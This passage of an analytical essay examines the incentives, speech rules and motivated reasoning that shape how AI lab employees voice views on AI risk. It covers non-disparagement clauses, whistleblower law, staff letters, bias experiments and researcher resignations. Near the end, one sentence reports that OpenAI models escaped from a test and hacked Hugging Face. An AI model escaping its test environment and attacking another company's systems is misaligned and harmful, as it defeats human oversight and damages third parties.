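Kelsey Piper of Vox made the terms public on 17 May. In a summary that Willison (2024) reproduces, she wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. On 23 May the company wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

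The release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Companies usually agree to mutual terms when someone negotiates a departure, and people with enough leverage to negotiate tend to be senior. This exception may therefore have left some of the best-informed former employees bound by the rule.

It was also hard to tell who had been released from the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* has an incomplete list of more than 500 former employees who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported a release. The employee from 2017 gave one reason. His email from OpenAI let him criticize the company, but he thought he still could not mention that the agreement had existed, so he kept quiet until he asked for and received permission. In other, broader emails, OpenAI said it did not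 intend to enforce the agreement at all.

The main effect of such a contract is to make silence uninformative. Suppose that half of the people who leave a lab have serious criticisms, and that 40% of these critics speak up if they are free to (both figures are invented). When a free leaver says nothing, the chance that she is a critic falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If a contract silences everyone, we learn nothing from her silence, and the chance stays at 50%. An outsider who doesn't know about the contract will lower the estimate to 37.5%, then lower it further each time someone else leaves silently. The secrecy clause therefore did more harm to public understanding than the ban on criticism did by itself.

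The agreements also still applied after people moved to another employer. The list of former OpenAI employees included staff at Anthropic and at the British and American AI safety institutes, but it did not show who was bound by an agreement. One commenter doubted that the clause mattered much for people in those jobs, since they have reasons to avoid attacking a particular company anyway. He added that it is worse for someone to be bound the more senior and credible they are.

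### Anthropic's agreements and the review of research

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and was now removing them. He said former staff were free to say that they had signed, and the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed.

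A company that presents itself as the careful developer had used a milder version of the same clause. Lawyers often reuse standard terms, and neither case proves that managers set out to hide warnings about AI, but both clauses had a similar effect on what outsiders could hear.

Publication review affects findings more than opinions. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. It could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, and some of the researchers said it was especially reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. A current employee said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks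 security research.

The dispute at OpenAI was about economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. WIRED reported this in December, along with unnamed sources' claims that OpenAI had become less willing to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. OpenAI disputed this account. Kwon had argued in an internal message that the company should "build solutions" to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was itself releasing AI.

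Labs have commercial reasons for much of their publication review. Publishing a better training method gives it to competitors, and withholding such papers doesn't distort anyone's view of the danger. Review does distort that view when it is stricter for bad news. Suppose a team completes five reassuring studies and five worrying ones, all accurate, and reviewers hold back three of the worrying ones. Outsiders then see five reassuring studies and two worrying ones, and a reader who trusts the published record will underestimate the danger. Publication review can therefore change other people's beliefs even when it doesn't change the researchers' own.

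### What the law protects

Whistleblower law protects people who report a danger or a breach of the law, but it gives much less help to those who merely think their employer's strategy is wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for frontier labs. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, and it may not punish them for doing so. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These employees may also report violations of SB 53. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists.

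SB 53's protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If Ruth does that job and has a test result showing that a model would help someone make a pathogen, she can report it. An engineer who trains the model may have to rely on general employment law. If Ruth has no such result but believes, based on published arguments, that the risk is 30%, SB 53 does not protect her for saying so.

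In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for anyone to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. It also protects people who go public in some cases, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But the report must concern a breach, so the directive doesn't cover a researcher who thinks a company is endangering the world while obeying the law.

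The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go somewhat further. It would protect staff who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even where no law forbids the conduct, and employers could not make them sign that protection away. Until Congress passes it, no federal law gives staff outside California comparable protection for warnings about legal but dangerous work. The bill wouldn't protect mere disagreement either.

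A much older California statute gives some protection for disagreement by barring employers from controlling their employees' political activities. It probably covers signing a letter in support of a bill, but it may not cover saying on a podcast that one's employer should stop training models. None of these laws can make a manager keep trusting an employee who has embarrassed the company, so they do little to reduce the pressure that Barnes ranked second.

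### Public letters as measurements

A public letter gives a rough measure of what staff feel able to say. They can sign by name, sign anonymously if the organizers allow it, or not sign. Their choice depends on what they believe and how much they expect signing to harm them.

The largest such letter from lab staff, "Pacing the Frontier", calls for building the ability to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026. Readers can count the anonymous signatures by employer in a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

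| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it was not dissent at either company. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Yet 186 people at the two companies signed anonymously. They can hardly have feared punishment for agreeing with their leaders, but they may have worried about online abuse, a future employer or a visa. Judging by these figures, roughly a fifth of the people willing to sign a letter will hide their names even when their employer approves of it. Only a rate well above that would point to fear of the employer.

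Google's share is well above it. The 17-point gap between Google and OpenAI is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that people are more likely to hide their names when their company hasn't endorsed what they are signing. Meta's share doesn't fit this explanation, though with only 62 signers its true share could easily be 10 points higher. The Google signers may also be a different mix of staff. The table leaves out the most frightened people at every company, since someone who doesn't trust the organizers to keep their name secret won't sign at all.

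A chief executive's signature can distort a letter in the other direction, because some employees may sign to please him. This preference falsification exaggerates worry. The 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic are better evidence of sincere worry than the 405 named ones, because their boss can't see that they signed.

Kuran's theory gives another reason not to treat the total as a count of believers. Imagine 100 employees who all want to sign. One will sign whatever happens, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, so all 100 sign. If the first loses her nerve, nobody signs, even though opinion at the company is the same. Some signers reasoned similarly. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone at the various labs sees that everyone else wants to slow down too.

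People with very different beliefs also signed the same document. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic says he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls building smarter-than-human machines without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

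Two letters from 2024 are better tests of dissent. Thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June, weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risk and to let staff go public when other channels fail, and they argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow because it deals with illegal conduct. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. If each of the four had withheld their name with the 18% probability found at OpenAI in 2026, all four would have done so about one time in a thousand. Four people are a small sample, and they may have decided together. Still, one would expect this kind of difference if the 2024 letter was risky to sign and the 2026 letter was not.

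In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former lab employees urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and held them responsible for serious harm. He vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic had written that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so signers at OpenAI were contradicting their employer while those at Anthropic were largely agreeing with theirs. The letter shows that speech rules did not stop everyone from publicly disagreeing with their employer, but the total number of signers overstates how many took a risk, because some had already left.

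### The figure of 82%

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. As reasons for silence, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity. If this were true of frontier labs, soft rules would be very strong there, since staff ought to be freest to speak in internal meetings.

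The number comes from Movchan Agency's own blog, a weak source for a claim about a whole industry. Agencies often run surveys to attract press attention, and a striking headline does that whether or not the sample is sound. "AI workers" could mean safety researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping sites, and we would learn nothing about speech rules at frontier labs from surveying the second group.

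The question was also much broader than the headline. It covered any concern about safety, capability or accuracy, and staying silent once was enough to count. An employee who once said nothing about an exaggerated sales demo would therefore be among the 82%. Just over half of the respondents (54%) said it had happened more than once.

Even if the figure is accurate, it may be ordinary. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% recalled feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss at least once. Their sample was also small, but it suggests that most office workers have kept quiet about a concern at some point. To show that AI labs are unusual, researchers would have to ask the same question at other workplaces.

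The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is conducting a more careful survey of employees at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It plans to recruit through channels that let it verify that respondents work there. It promises not to compare or rank the companies, so that respondents have no reason to make their employer look good. This should make the answers more honest, but it also means the survey won't show whether staff at one lab feel freer to speak than staff at another.

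### Insiders who speak openly

Some current employees say alarming things on camera. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, published interviews with current and former lab staff on frominside.ai. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His colleague Mary Phuong said viewers should certainly distrust her because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

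The interviews don't show how freely the average employee can speak. Palisade has published 12 of the 22 it recorded. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The only person from Anthropic in the series had already left the company.

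They do show that Google DeepMind lets at least some researchers discuss extinction in public. While working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. These cases are inconsistent with a rule that makes everyone play down the danger.

But giving a high estimate may no longer be what hurts an employee. According to SMARTmania, 1,489 AI researchers in a December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. Nanda's figure is close to that median. He also said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, a view that a careful developer would want its staff to hold.

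It would be riskier for staff to say that their own employer should stop, whatever its rivals do. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about a half, came close to this when he told Reuters that the companies could stop unilaterally. People who commented on "Pacing the Frontier" wanted anything from binding regulation to the mere option of a slowdown, but they mostly wrote about what governments or the industry should do. Swante Scholz of Google went further than most by writing, under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", but even he was endorsing a collective remedy. The insiders who told Mills that their companies should stop training new models spoke anonymously. A letter about coordination attracts people who believe in coordination, and many of them may sincerely think that stopping alone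 would be useless. But if speech rules do operate at the labs now, one would look for them in what staff say about their employer rather than in the risk percentages they give.

Paul Christiano's case is hard to reconcile even with this version. Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later for the US government, was on the list in 2024 of former staff whom an exit agreement might have silenced. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a statement that week he warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and said the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ghaffary quotes him at length in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

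Christiano, however, is a board member, not an employee. His job is to oversee the company, he has no manager to please, and his reputation would help him find a position elsewhere. The first half of his warning had also become acceptable to say at OpenAI, whose chief scientist had written that no one was prepared for what a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring. The second half was a real criticism of the organization he was joining, and OpenAI appointed him anyway. But he made that criticism before he had attended many board meetings. As he learns things he must keep confidential, he will be less free to explain his judgements, even though they will be better informed.

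## Motivated reasoning and financial stakes

A researcher who is free to speak and says what she believes may still be wrong in a direction that suits her. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the standard account of how this happens. People who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to produce it. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

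Evidence does little to limit motivated reasoning about AI risk. A researcher who hopes her model is good at mathematics has to give up that hope if it scores badly on tests. But no test result settles the chance of a catastrophe, and a clever, well-read person can make a respectable case for 2% or for 60%. Motivated reasoning should therefore distort estimates of catastrophe more than forecasts of benchmark scores, and expertise may not protect against it.

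Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that the person acts on the belief even in private. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reviews an experiment in which financial advisers who earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely than other advisers to choose it for themselves. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes a similar finding from the 2008 financial crisis. Managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. They would presumably have rented if they had privately feared a crash.

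Motivated reasoning is harder to separate from socialization because most employees both own shares and work closely with colleagues. It would be easier to compare an employee who owns many shares but works alone and rarely talks to colleagues with a contractor who is in the office every day but owns none. If only the employee came to think the danger was small, the shares would be the more likely cause, whereas socialization would be if only the contractor did. The two explanations also overlap, since wanting colleagues' approval is itself a stake.

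### What people stand to lose

Equity is the most obvious stake at a lab. It can be most of what an employee owns, as it was for Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. Staff who leave early usually give up their unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

Privately believing that the risk is low benefits an engineer because it lets her keep her job and shares with a clear conscience, not because it can raise the share price. Money should therefore most distort whichever belief decides whether she can stay, which may not be her estimate of the risk.

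Stakes other than money can bias reasoning in the same way. If a researcher concludes that her lab is doing harm, she may have to leave a field she has trained in for ten years, lose touch with friends who stay, and accept that she has spent those years making the world more dangerous. She may also lose status. In Qureshi's interview with Jasmine Sun, "doomer" is described as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

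Campaigners at nonprofits have a motive to reject the conclusion that the risk is small. Someone who turned down a lab salary to warn people about extinction would have to accept that the sacrifice was unnecessary. But campaigners also have a motive to believe the risk is small, because it is distressing to expect their families to die, so it isn't obvious which way their bias should go overall. Lab staff don't have this conflict, since money, pride and peace of mind all favour a lower estimate.

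Higher pay doesn't necessarily mean more bias. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. The participants then rated the task on a scale from −5 to 5. According to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues collected, those paid $20 rated it 0.4 points higher than people who weren't paid to say anything, while those paid $1 rated it 1.8 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to call the task enjoyable, while people paid $1 needed to believe what they were saying. The experiment was small, but if the explanation is right, a modestly paid campaigner may need to believe in the work more than a rich engineer does.

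### Experiments that assign the stake

People choose their jobs, so observing them at work can't show that a financial stake changed their minds. Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour the side they represent, but that they also choose which side to work for. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave 94 people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each person played one side, guessed what the judge had awarded, and then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement with an opponent. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560 earned a $1 bonus, and every delay in the negotiation cost both sides money. *Bargaining, Perception,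 Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design in detail.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others learned afterwards. Both groups had the same stake when they negotiated, but only the first knew theirs while reading. Learning their side first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500. It also raised the share of pairs who failed to settle from 6% to 28%. In a 2019 replication, the effects on the guesses and on people's ideas of a fair settlement were about half as large on average, but still substantial.

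The result suggests that a financial stake biases how people take in evidence more than it changes conclusions they have already reached. If so, a researcher who studied the arguments about AI risk as a student should be less biased by her job than one who first encountered them as a lab employee with shares. This is worth checking because many recruits arrive with no firm view.

The bias can also be partly corrected by asking people to consider arguments against their own side. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) repeated the experiment, but warned participants that people tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case and asked them to write those weaknesses down. This brought the two sides' guesses much closer together.

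Participants in these experiments were amateurs playing for a few dollars. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele therefore went to four international debating competitions, where organizers assign sides at random and skilled debaters badly want to win. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they could win money by accurately estimating how likely certain factual statements were to be true and how likely their side was to win the same debate in other rooms.

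The two groups of debaters held the same beliefs before they knew their sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated facts that suited their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. However, the two groups did not clearly differ before the debate in how they divided money between charities.

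Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly reduce the gaps between the two sides, even though debaters could then list more of those arguments. In the two competitions with a next-day follow-up, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters were only about half as biased about the facts, but they were just as confident in their side. Schwardmann and colleagues attributed part of the effect to preparation. Debaters spend their time finding arguments for their own side, then don't adjust enough for that one-sided search.

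Unlike the debaters, an engineer at a lab usually doesn't need to persuade anybody, but an assigned role seems to be enough to bias someone's judgement. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Dan Simon and colleagues in which participants' verdicts leaned towards the side they had been given, even though they knew the judge had already decided the case. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger found in 2020 that merely giving people an incentive to advocate for someone changed their beliefs about that person's character and guilt. Practising lawyers showed the bias too, although they are trained to keep their own judgement separate.

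Fewer experiments assign a financial stake on its own. A 2011 study by Guy Mayraz, which Bénabou cites, randomly assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions of that price differed depending on whether they would gain from a rise, even though accurate predictions earned them money. This resembles the bias that lab staff are suspected of, except that the participants learned the true price soon afterwards.

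Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested whether owning financial assets changes people's political views. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The investors became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process, though their votes could hardly affect what their assets were worth. They also became more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Owning the assets may have led them to follow the news and learn something true, in which case they would have changed their views because of shared evidence rather than wishful thinking. Someone who joins an AI company and starts reading about AI every day could change her mind about its risks for either reason.

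### From debaters to lab staff

The experiments show that having a stake can change people's sincere beliefs within minutes, even when they are capable and know the other side's arguments. That makes it hard to argue that lab researchers are too intelligent or too honest to be affected.

These studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect at an AI lab. The debaters' gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread), which would be about 7 percentage points in the 2021 survey of AI researchers by employer. The survey was too small to detect a gap of that size between OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The gap between MIRI and everyone else was roughly 50 points, and even the average effect in the older laboratory studies, about 0.87 standard deviations, would account for less than half of it.

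An employee's bias could be larger than a debater's, because she has years to collect arguments for her side instead of 15 minutes, and much more money at stake. It could also be smaller. Debaters argue for one side as hard as they can, while a safety researcher's job is to look for faults in her own company's models, which is similar to listing the weaknesses in one's own case. She also chose her employer, so part of what looks like bias may be a view she already held.

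### Bénabou's model of collective denial

The experiments were about bias in individuals, but the economist Roland Bénabou asked when bias would spread among colleagues. In his model, people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its value. Anyone who receives bad news can face it or ignore it, by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Ignoring it feels better while they wait for the outcome, because they feel hope instead of dread, but it leads them to continue a project they should drop.

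Suppose Ruth and her colleagues learn that their project probably does harm. In this simplified version, the project is worth 1 to each of them if the news is good and −1 if it is bad, and they had given good news an 80% chance. Ruth's own work accounts for 30% of the outcome and her colleagues' work for 70%. Working makes her worse off by 0.1, and she gives hope and dread 0.35 times the weight of the outcome. The table shows how well off she is after bad news.

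| | Ruth faces the news | Ruth ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues face it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Her colleagues ignore it | −0.945 | −0.89 |

She always loses 0.4 by ignoring the news, 0.1 through wasted effort and 0.3 through harm from her own work, but how much better it makes her feel varies.

If her colleagues face the news, they stop work and cause no harm, so she has nothing to dread. Ignoring the news would let her look forward to a success worth 1, and that anticipation gives her 0.35. This is less than 0.4, so she faces the news.

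If her colleagues ignore the news, they carry on and do 0.7 of harm whatever she does. If she faces this, she feels dread worth −0.245 (0.35 × −0.7). If she ignores it, she can be hopeful, but only partly, because she knows she ignores bad news and so trusts her reassuring memory only as far as the original 80%. Her hope is worth 0.35 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.21. The difference between hope and dread is now 0.455, which is more than 0.4, so she ignores the news too.

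Her colleagues haven't persuaded her of anything or put any pressure on her. They have only made the truth more painful. Denial spreads like this when other people's denial makes one worse off. If the project would still do some good after bad news, her colleagues' optimism would help her, the news would be easier to face, and she would have less reason to ignore it. Bénabou gives the condition under which a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

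(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*)(−*L*)

Here *q* is the original chance of good news, *H* and *L* are the project's value after good and bad news, and *α* is the share of the outcome that depends on one's own work. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.7, so the condition holds. Both outcomes are then possible for people whose weight on hope and dread is between about 0.31 and 0.40. If only 20% of the outcome depended on Ruth's colleagues, the right side would be 0.2, and she would face the news whatever they did.

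The model predicts more shared denial at companies that pay in equity, because shares tie an employee's future more closely to what her colleagues do. It also predicts that staff follow their leaders into realism or denial, because the leaders' decisions affect everyone else the most. Two labs with similar staff and the same evidence could therefore develop different prevailing views. The model also explains why an organization might protect dissenters in advance, since after bad news everyone may prefer not to hear from them.

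The model is hard to apply to extinction, though. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who own no shares and have never met an AI researcher. These people depend on the labs' decisions as much as lab staff do and have even less influence over them, so they have the same reason to ignore the risk. Lab staff differ mainly in how much they gain if all goes well. A lab also keeps producing new evidence, so Ruth would have to ignore each new warning, which the worried insiders who spoke to Mills evidently did not do.

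### The letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within five days of his dismissal.

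At the time, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and critics concluded that employees had signed for the money.

Employees with shares to sell had a financial reason to sign, but there were other possible motives. Those loyal to Altman, who had hired many of them and built a company they were proud of, would sign to get him back. Others who cared little either way might sign because nearly everyone else had, and because missing names would be easy to notice if he returned. An employee with no shares and no loyalty to Altman could also sincerely judge that the board had acted recklessly, since it had given almost no reasons for its decision and a mass move to Microsoft would have put the same researchers in a company with no nonprofit board to restrain it.

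If about 95% of the people with each of these motives would have signed, we cannot infer from a signature which motive led to it. The motives could also combine, since an employee who stood to lose a fortune would have found the case against the board easier to believe. That would be motivated reasoning, even though she would have sincerely described it as honest judgement.

The motives of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, are also hard to determine. He sat on the board that dismissed Altman, but three days later he signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. He may have changed his mind when he saw that the company could collapse, given in to colleagues, or feared losing what he had built.

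Details about who signed the letter would be more informative than the total number of signatures. If money was decisive, employees who had just joined and had no shares to sell should have signed less often, or later, than those about to become rich. If peer pressure was decisive, people should have signed soon after their closest colleagues did. Interviews with the few dozen people who didn't sign would also help. However, the letter was about who should run OpenAI, so signatures aren't a direct measure of how dangerous employees thought AI was.

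### High estimates from people with shares

Many lab employees don't give low estimates of the danger, though we would expect them to if equity made people play it down. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Lab researchers are also pessimistic about more immediate dangers. When Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea, because few jobs might be left.

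This is good evidence against a simple form of the theory, in which money lowers researchers' risk estimates. Money may instead bias researchers toward believing that their work reduces the danger. Nanda says he decided to stay because he believes this about his own work. He could raise his risk estimate to 50% and still stay, and his work might then seem even more important.

This belief is also very hard to check. Suppose Ruth thinks her research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 29.99%, while a critic thinks it raises the risk to 30.01% by helping her lab release models sooner. Nobody could measure either effect. Ruth can take the more flattering view without ignoring any evidence or changing her estimate of 30%, so the limit Kunda described hardly restricts her.

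The debating experiments make the reply more plausible. Motions that produced a large bias about the facts did not tend to produce a large bias in confidence, so a stake can distort one belief without distorting another. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but no less confident that their side was stronger. Experienced AI researchers might similarly judge the risk realistically but still judge their own lab too generously.

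People who have left the labs dispute this kind of belief. Geoffrey Irving, for example, thinks the companies exaggerate how much of the danger is a coordination problem, according to SMARTmania. If he is right, "someone else would build it anyway" is a weaker excuse than many employees think. But Irving may have his own motives for believing he was right to leave.

Like other arguments from motive, the reply is useful only if it can be tested. For example, if it is right, then among people who give the same estimate of the risk, those with large shareholdings should be more likely than those without to say that their employer makes the world safer.

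Researchers could also check for bias without knowing the true risk, by asking staff at each lab which lab is the most careful. If most people at every lab named their own, most people at all but one of the labs would be wrong. That would show that something was distorting their judgement, but not necessarily money, because people who had joined the lab they already considered the most careful would give the same answers.

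## What departing staff reveal

Someone who has resigned from an AI lab no longer has a manager there to please, and often knows what former colleagues say in private. Journalists and campaigners therefore tend to treat a former employee's fears about AI as evidence of what current staff really think. Whether this is justified depends on what the former employee believed at each stage of the job, and whom she told.

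Suppose a researcher named Ruth gave a reporter a 10% estimate of the risk from AI while she worked at a lab, then gives an estimate of 30% in an interview a year after resigning. At least three histories could explain the difference.

| Belief on joining (%) | Belief on her last day (%) | Belief a year later (%) | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | A speech rule hid her view, and hiring had failed to screen it out |
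| 30 | 10 | 30 | Socialization or motivated reasoning changed her view, and the effect wore off |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | She saw evidence at work that alarmed her |

A memo or message from before she left would be the best evidence of whether she already had doubts or changed her mind later. Her memory is less reliable, because a person who has just changed her mind may sincerely recall having had doubts all along. How soon her stated views change after she leaves also helps a little. She stops needing her manager's trust the day she leaves, though confidentiality terms still matter, while her colleagues' influence should fade over months as she talks to other people. She keeps any shares she has already earned, so a bias they cause may not fade at all.

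Even a well-documented case is about one person. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Ten such resignations would imply 500 worried employees if one in 50 resigns in public, but only 20 if one in two does. Nobody knows the rate, so we can't use the count to work out how many worried people remain.

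Staff who leave publicly are also an unrepresentative sample. Most people who change jobs don't write an open letter about it, and reporters have little to quote from those who leave quietly. Those who do write one have a decision to justify, and after giving up a salary and a circle of friends, they would find it painful to conclude that the lab was fine. Landymore adds in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that such letters sometimes advertise the writer or a new start-up.

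### Jacob Coxon

The most widely read resignation so far is Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The announcement had more than 115 million views by the following day. He was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

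He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. In November he pledged to donate his equity, according to the contents list of Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*.

Leaving two months early is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. It also fits the theory that equity distorts judgement, because with nothing vested at Anthropic, he had less reason to think well of it. However, he did have a stake in OpenAI and criticised it at least as harshly.

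Coxon seems to have been worried before Anthropic hired him. Its reputation for safety was part of why he moved there, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. That is self-selection, and he also sounds like someone who would have done well in Anthropic's culture interview. A company that hires people for their commitment to a mission can expect some of them to leave if they decide the company isn't serving it.

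Four months is also a short time for colleagues to change anyone's mind. In March's model, with the invented learning rate of 0.1 a month used earlier, a newcomer would still have about two-thirds of his original disagreements after four months.

New evidence also played some part. Coxon said he had become more worried because of incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. But he described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped", which doesn't sound like a response to a single result.

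He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was calling it irresponsible to take part in the race, and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. A colleague could accept every fact he reported and still think that a careful company should stay in the race.

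A researcher who quit Anthropic wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If so, they understate their fears to reporters. This testimony is valuable because few people hear both versions. But they may also exaggerate their fears in private, since sounding frightened may earn respect at a company whose leaders talk about extinction.

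Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so this counts against the theory that money makes people play down the danger. They may worry more because they have seen more of the evidence, but many of them probably also joined when the company was small and attracted mainly people who were already afraid of AI.

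Coxon also claimed that the two labs differ. He said many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake for civilization, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces this part of his thread in Turkish.

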